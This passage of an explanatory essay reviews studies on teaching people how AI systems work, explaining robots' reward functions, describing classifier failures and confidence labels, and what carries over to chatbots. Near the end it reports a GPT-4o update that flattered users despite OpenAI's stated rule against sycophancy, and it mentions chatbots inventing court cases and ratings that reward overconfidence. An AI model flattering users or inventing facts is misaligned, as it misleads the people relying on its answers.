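Longer, more active lessons may change people's understanding more. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026), 162 first-year computing students at a Finnish university trained a tiny language model in a web browser and could watch its output develop from random characters into more coherent text. Before and after the exercise, they explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text.

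Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated an English result, fell from 37 to 10. Explanations citing the training data rose from 20 to 62. The belief about searching resembles the one Schwartz described in *Mata v. Avianca*, so correcting it could matter in practice. But Pope and Tedre did not test whether students relied on chatbots differently afterwards, and they had no comparison group.

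The exercise could also have taught students something that doesn't carry over well to commercial systems. Many wrote that a model fails because it had too little training data or was trained too briefly. This is true of a model trained for a few minutes on children's stories, but it is a poor explanation of why a leading chatbot invents a court case, because that also depends on whether its developers rewarded guessing.

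In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) did measure behaviour. They ran a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models work and fail. Pupils also practised predicting whether a chatbot would answer a question well, trying the question, judging the reply, and then revising the question or asking another.

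Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot, but half of these questions left out information it needed. Workshop pupils used 51.5% of the incomplete questions as written, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When workshop pupils used an incomplete question, they asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. Workshop pupils' final answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

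The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Still, a doubling in follow-up questions is a larger change in behaviour than any of the shorter lessons produced. Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and knowledge of it did not reliably predict their behaviour, which is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people what they learned.

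Teaching people which tasks not to give a chatbot may also help. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both reduced people's intention to ask about higher-risk problems but had no detectable effect for lower-risk ones. This effect was more selective than that of the Estonian lesson, though the study measured only what people said they would do.

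### False confidence or the wrong lesson?

Feeling informed may make people less careful, which could explain the disappointing results. Several findings are consistent with this. The better-informed writers in Rismani and colleagues' study found the tool easier to use, and Chen and colleagues found that watching any of their videos made people surer of their judgements about what language models can think or feel. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

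But greater confidence didn't always go with greater reliance. The Estonian students who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, yet they were no more confident in their answers than the control group and rejected more of ChatGPT's advice. Chen and colleagues' machine video increased people's confidence in using language models in the first experiment and made people warier of contradictory answers in the second. None of these studies shows that confidence caused mistakes.

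It may matter more that the lessons didn't cover what people needed to do. All the participants in Rismani and colleagues' study noticed errors in the suggestions, so they already knew the tool was fallible. They needed to read each suggestion closely. The video might even have misled them, because language models seldom misspell words and the planted errors came from an extra step that the researchers had added. Someone who learned that the tool filters its suggestions could also have assumed that it removes mistakes, when it only removed duplicates and blocked content.

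The Estonian lesson had a similar gap, because knowing that ChatGPT predicts the next token doesn't tell a student which four of eight answers are wrong. One of the wrong answers relied on an object weighing −200 grams, which a student could catch by checking the working, without knowing anything about language models. Clerc and colleagues' pupils had practised judging replies and following them up, and they did more of this in the test.

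This second explanation fits more of the evidence, but Clerc and colleagues' workshop was also much longer than the other lessons and explained how models work. A fairer test would compare two lessons of equal length, one on how a model works and one on checking its output, and measure both confidence and errors.

Practice in checking suggestions would probably help less against slanted autocomplete. A writer can find a spelling mistake by reading a single suggestion carefully, but a slanted suggestion may be a reasonable argument. To notice the slant, the writer would have to think of the arguments the tool never suggests.

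## Robots and classifiers that explain their goals and weak spots

Some robots and classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) can disclose what trade-offs they make or which of their answers are wrong, and users can check these disclosures against what the system does. Users can't learn such details about a particular system from a general lesson about language models. Robots are the simplest place to start because engineers often write a robot's goal as a short formula.

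### A robot that trades speed against spills

Engineers call this formula a reward function, and they often write it as a weighted sum:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature, a measurable aspect of what the robot does, and each w is the weight the robot gives that feature. X's feed formula has the same form, and its features are predicted actions such as replies.

Suppose a household robot carries coffee, and its reward R depends only on time and spills. It loses 1 point for each second and w points for each millilitre spilled. The table shows R for three speeds and three values of w.

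| Speed | Time | Spilled | w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 s | 3 ml | −16 | −22 | −46 |
| Medium | 15 s | 1 ml | −17 | −19 | −27 |
| Slow | 25 s | 0 ml | −25 | −25 | −25 |

The robot picks the speed with the highest R, which is fast when w is 2, medium when w is 4 and slow when w is 12. An owner with a new carpet may want the slow robot but buy the medium one, and believe it is careful enough until it stains the carpet.

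The plainest disclosure states the weights, for example that one spilled millilitre counts as much as four seconds of delay. An owner who would wait 12 seconds to save a millilitre then knows that the weight on spills is too low. A complete list of the reward's terms also lets the owner see what is missing. This robot's reward has no term for noise, so making coffee at 3 a.m. would score the same as making it during the day.

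People don't always believe what a robot tells them about itself, though. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) tested robots that either told their human partners what to do or explained their own behavior. Many participants questioned whether the explanations were true, and the commands worked better.

### Inferring the weights from behaviour

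An owner can also infer the weights by watching the robot. If it carries a full cup at medium speed, the weight on spills, w, must be between 2.5 and 10, because the fast speed would score higher below 2.5 and the slow speed would score higher above 10. Watching it carry an empty cup doesn't help the owner estimate w, because the robot would move fast whatever the weight.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, designed a method for choosing the most informative situations to show people. It treats the observer as someone who starts with a belief about the weights and updates it by Bayes' rule:

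P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × P(ξ₂ | θ) × …

Here θ is one possible set of weights, P(θ) is how likely the observer thought those weights were beforehand, and each ξ is the path the robot took in one situation. The method adds one situation at a time, choosing whichever most raises the observer's belief in the true weights.

Everything then depends on P(ξ | θ), which says how well the observer thinks a path fits a set of weights. A perfect observer would rule out any weights for which the path was not exactly the best one. For such an observer, one well-chosen example was enough in the researchers' driving simulation, because every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. Real people can't see differences that small. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more forgiving versions, in which an observer keeps θ in play as long as its best path is close to the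 one they saw, or merely lowers its probability as the gap grows. They also tried three measures of closeness:

- the difference in reward between the two paths
- the average physical distance between them
- whether both paths follow the same strategy, such as merging behind another car

They tested these versions on 161 people, who watched a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane road with one other car. For each of six new situations, participants then picked which of four paths the car would take and rated their confidence. That rating counted for them if they were right and against them if they were wrong.

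The best version ruled out weights whose best path was physically too far from the one observed. People taught with it scored significantly higher than those taught by the method that assumed perfect observers (p = 0.025). But the researchers chose it for this comparison after seeing that it had done best of several versions, which biases the comparison in its favor. Most of the other versions did little better than the perfect-observer method. Seeing more examples didn't help by itself.

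In a harder test, Huang and colleagues compared chosen examples with the ones a passenger would happen to see. The best version was not significantly better than eight random situations (p = 0.23). The researchers then noticed that participants who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged ahead. They did worse on such situations than people who had seen neither. When the researchers made the chosen examples cover every strategy, the best version's advantage over random examples was barely significant (p = 0.049). Randomly chosen examples that covered every strategy were not significantly better than purely random ones (p = 0.159).

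With so many comparisons, a p-value of 0.049 is weak evidence that the full method works. There seems to be stronger evidence that people make the mistake it was meant to fix, and that mistake is easy to make outside the laboratory. For example, an owner who has only seen the coffee robot rush with empty cups may expect it to rush with full ones.

### What to explain when there are many features

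A reward function with two weights is easy to state, but a robot that cleans, cooks and carries might have one with 20. Sanneman and Shah (2022) compared a wide range of explanations of reward functions of different sizes in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*.

To do this, they needed a way to measure how well someone understands a reward function. *Transparent Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis (Sanneman, 2023), proposes four measures and finds that they reflect two underlying abilities. The thesis calls these feature alignment, which is knowing the features and their weights, and policy alignment, which is knowing what the robot will do. A person can have one without the other. Someone who thinks that w is 9 when it is 4 will still correctly predict that the coffee robot moves at medium speed, while someone who knows that w is 4 may get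 the arithmetic wrong and predict the fast speed.

As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and found the task more demanding. Stating the reward directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but workload was higher when people received complete or nearly complete information. Abstraction, which groups related features, was the most effective of the other formats. For example, the owner of a robot with separate weights for spills, scratches, chips and dents could learn how much weight it gives to damage in general. With complex rewards, workload was also lower with abstractions, and people rated them more favourably.

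Grouping loses detail, which matters to an owner who minds stains much more than scratches. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, set out this trade-off mathematically. Their method chooses the grouping Z that maximizes

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

where X is the full set of features and Y is the reward. The first term measures how much the grouped explanation reveals about the reward, and the second how much detail about the features it contains. A larger β penalizes detail more, so it produces fewer, broader groups.

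In experiments on two simple simulated tasks, more detailed explanations were associated with a higher workload. Explanations that described the reward more accurately were associated with better knowledge of the features, but with better predictions of behaviour in only one of the tasks. The researchers suspect that the other task's more complicated pictures were the reason. If so, an explanation can contain the right information and still fail to help people predict behaviour because of how it is displayed.

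Combining formats may also help. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. Each person saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the AI predicted, maps of what it was paying attention to, both or neither. Only those who saw both understood the AI significantly better than those who saw neither.

### A robot that says what it is unsure of

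In the cases so far, the robot's weights were fixed and the owner had to learn them. Many robots instead learn their weights from people, who guide the robot's arm through a task by hand. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people could teach these robots faster if they could see the gaps in what the robots have learned.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested one way to show them. Suppose someone demonstrates how to carry a mug across a table and always keeps it upright, but passes a laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy watching the mug. Merker and colleagues describe the chance of each demonstrated path τ as

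P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ is a feature of the path, θ is how much the person cares about it and β is how much attention they paid to it. If β for the laptop is close to zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever θ is, so no amount of analysis will recover the person's real preference.

The robot can at least detect the problem by comparing how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with the variation expected if the person had been attending to that feature. It then names the likely gap, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

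Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave extra demonstrations under three conditions, and the researchers measured how much the demonstrations improved what the robot learned. Their scale runs from the worst available path to the best, so 0.01 is one per cent of that range.

| What happened before the extra demonstrations | Change in the robot's performance |
|---|---|
| The robot just asked for more | −0.018 |
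| The robot showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature it was unsure of | +0.021 |

Only naming the feature helped, and the gain was small. Watching the robot's current attempt did not help, and people often misidentified afterwards what it had got wrong.

Most of the gain came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, it assumed that people were now attending to that feature and gave their demonstrations more weight as evidence about it. Without this adjustment, the change was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. With the adjustment applied in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The disclosure still matters, because without it the robot has no good reason to assume that people are attending to the feature. But the experiment provides only weak evidence that people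 gave better demonstrations.

The conditions were also favourable, because participants knew all four objectives from the start and the robot always named the right feature, which a real robot sometimes wouldn't do. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five of the 12 participants preferred having the feature named, five preferred watching the robot's attempt and two preferred neither.

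### Telling people where a classifier fails

Users often know a classifier's goal well enough. Someone who uses an app to identify birds knows that it is meant to name the species, but they also need to know when it will be wrong.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) propose short statements about how a system performs on particular groups of cases. They argue that these descriptions should be actionable, so that users know when to override the AI and what to do instead. The descriptions should also be simple enough to remember and limited to the most common or most serious failures.

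To see why the group matters, suppose the bird app is right on 95% of 80 ordinary photos and 40% of 20 gull photos, while its user would be right on 70% of each group.

| What the user does | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the app | 84 |
| Distrusts it in general and follows it half the time, at random | 77 |
| Follows it except on gulls | 90 |

A warning that the app is only 84% accurate gives this user no way to beat 84. A warning about gulls does.

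Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions on 225 people who were detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them spot the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was strong. General lessons and disclaimers have mostly failed to do both. To get both benefits, the developer must have found the weak spot and the user must be able to recognize a case that falls in it, for example by telling a gull from a tern when the warning is about gulls.

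### Confidence labels

A system can also attach a confidence level to each answer, so users don't have to recognize the difficult cases themselves. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was scripted and was right on half the puzzles.

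On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven others, it was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People tended to accept high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice, even when this was a mistake.

The researchers call the first group "calibrated", but the word usually means something weaker. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days they give an 80% chance of rain, but nobody can tell in advance which days will stay dry. In this experiment, a "calibrated" label always pointed towards the truth, which no real system can guarantee. Everyone saw both kinds of label from the same AI, so the experiment compares helpful labels with misleading ones, not a calibrated system with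 a miscalibrated one. A calibrated system would produce both kinds of label, and its benefit would probably fall between 2 and 20 points.

The puzzles also differed between the groups and came in a fixed order, which could explain part of the gap. Still, people do seem to act on confidence labels, so the labels help only as far as they are accurate.

Users may not give developers much credit for helpful labels. On a four-point scale, participants rated advice with helpful labels only slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones (2.21 and 2.09). Their ratings depended much more on how sure the AI sounded, averaging 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice. A developer who tuned a system on such ratings would have an incentive to make it overconfident.

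Confidence labels also don't show whether a tool predicts the right target. A "high confidence" label beside the hospital risk score could have been accurate about cost and still made doctors more likely to overlook the sickest patients.

### Predicting an AI and using it well

Huang and colleagues tested whether people could predict what a car would do. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption that people who can predict a system also know when to rely on it. They used photographs of meals and an AI that judged whether the meals' fat content was above a certain level.

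The AI explained its decisions either by showing four meals it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people saw these explanations and the true fat content, and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with help from the AI's recommendation and explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
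|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Judged the meal correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this AI after predicting its decisions | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred this AI after making their own decisions | 37% | 63% |

The two explanations would have seemed equally good based on the prediction test alone. Users of the real tool preferred the ingredient list, even though it left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

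They suggest that the prediction test forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can just glance at it. This fits a follow-up in which 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and most preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction test.

The explanations helped somewhat. People got 46% of the meals right on their own, 68% with only a recommendation, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. The two types of explanation led to similar accuracy overall because they differed only when the AI was wrong, which is when an explanation can help most.

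This is a reason to be cautious about the robot studies. Huang and colleagues' participants never had to decide when to take control of the car, and Sanneman and Shah measured understanding and workload. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, argues more broadly that researchers learn little from many experiments on explanations because they define the decision too loosely. A better test of the car would let passengers intervene, with a stated penalty for intervening needlessly and a larger one for failing to intervene before a crash.

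### How much of this carries over to chatbots

Developers also tune language models with a reward function, as Sanneman, Tucker and Shah point out. But the reward model is itself a large neural network, so nobody can print it as a short list of weights. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior* notes that training on people's choices between answers doesn't capture why they preferred one to another. A developer could honestly say that the target is a high score from the reward model, but users still wouldn't know what earns a high score.

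The developer could publish the few weights that people choose, such as how much users' approval counts toward the total score. This would have been informative before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It would still leave out what each signal had learned to reward.

Abstractions and examples look more promising. A company could show how its chatbot answers opposite versions of the same question, much as Huang and colleagues showed both ways of merging. It could also list the subjects on which the chatbot most often invents facts. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that it is impossible to list every use and output of a general-purpose model, so neither the examples nor the list could cover every situation. The driving study suggests that in the situations left out, people will extrapolate too confidently from the examples they have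 seen.

Some companies publish statements of how they want their models to behave. In the February 2025 version of its statement, the Model Spec, OpenAI instructed its models not to be sycophantic. Two months later, it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The Model Spec described the behavior OpenAI wanted, but training had rewarded something slightly different. Users who took the Model Spec as a description of how ChatGPT actually behaved would have been more confident than other users that its praise was sincere.

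Such statements are still useful, because they give outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Without one, OpenAI could have claimed that the flattery was just a friendly personality. The statements would be much more useful to users if the company also tested each model against them and published how often it broke each rule. Instead of reading only that the model should not flatter them, users might learn that it sided with the user in 30% of quarrels where the user was clearly wrong, which someone who has just had a quarrel could act on. A shop that builds an assistant on the model would also need to publish its own instructions, since the developer's statement can't cover them.
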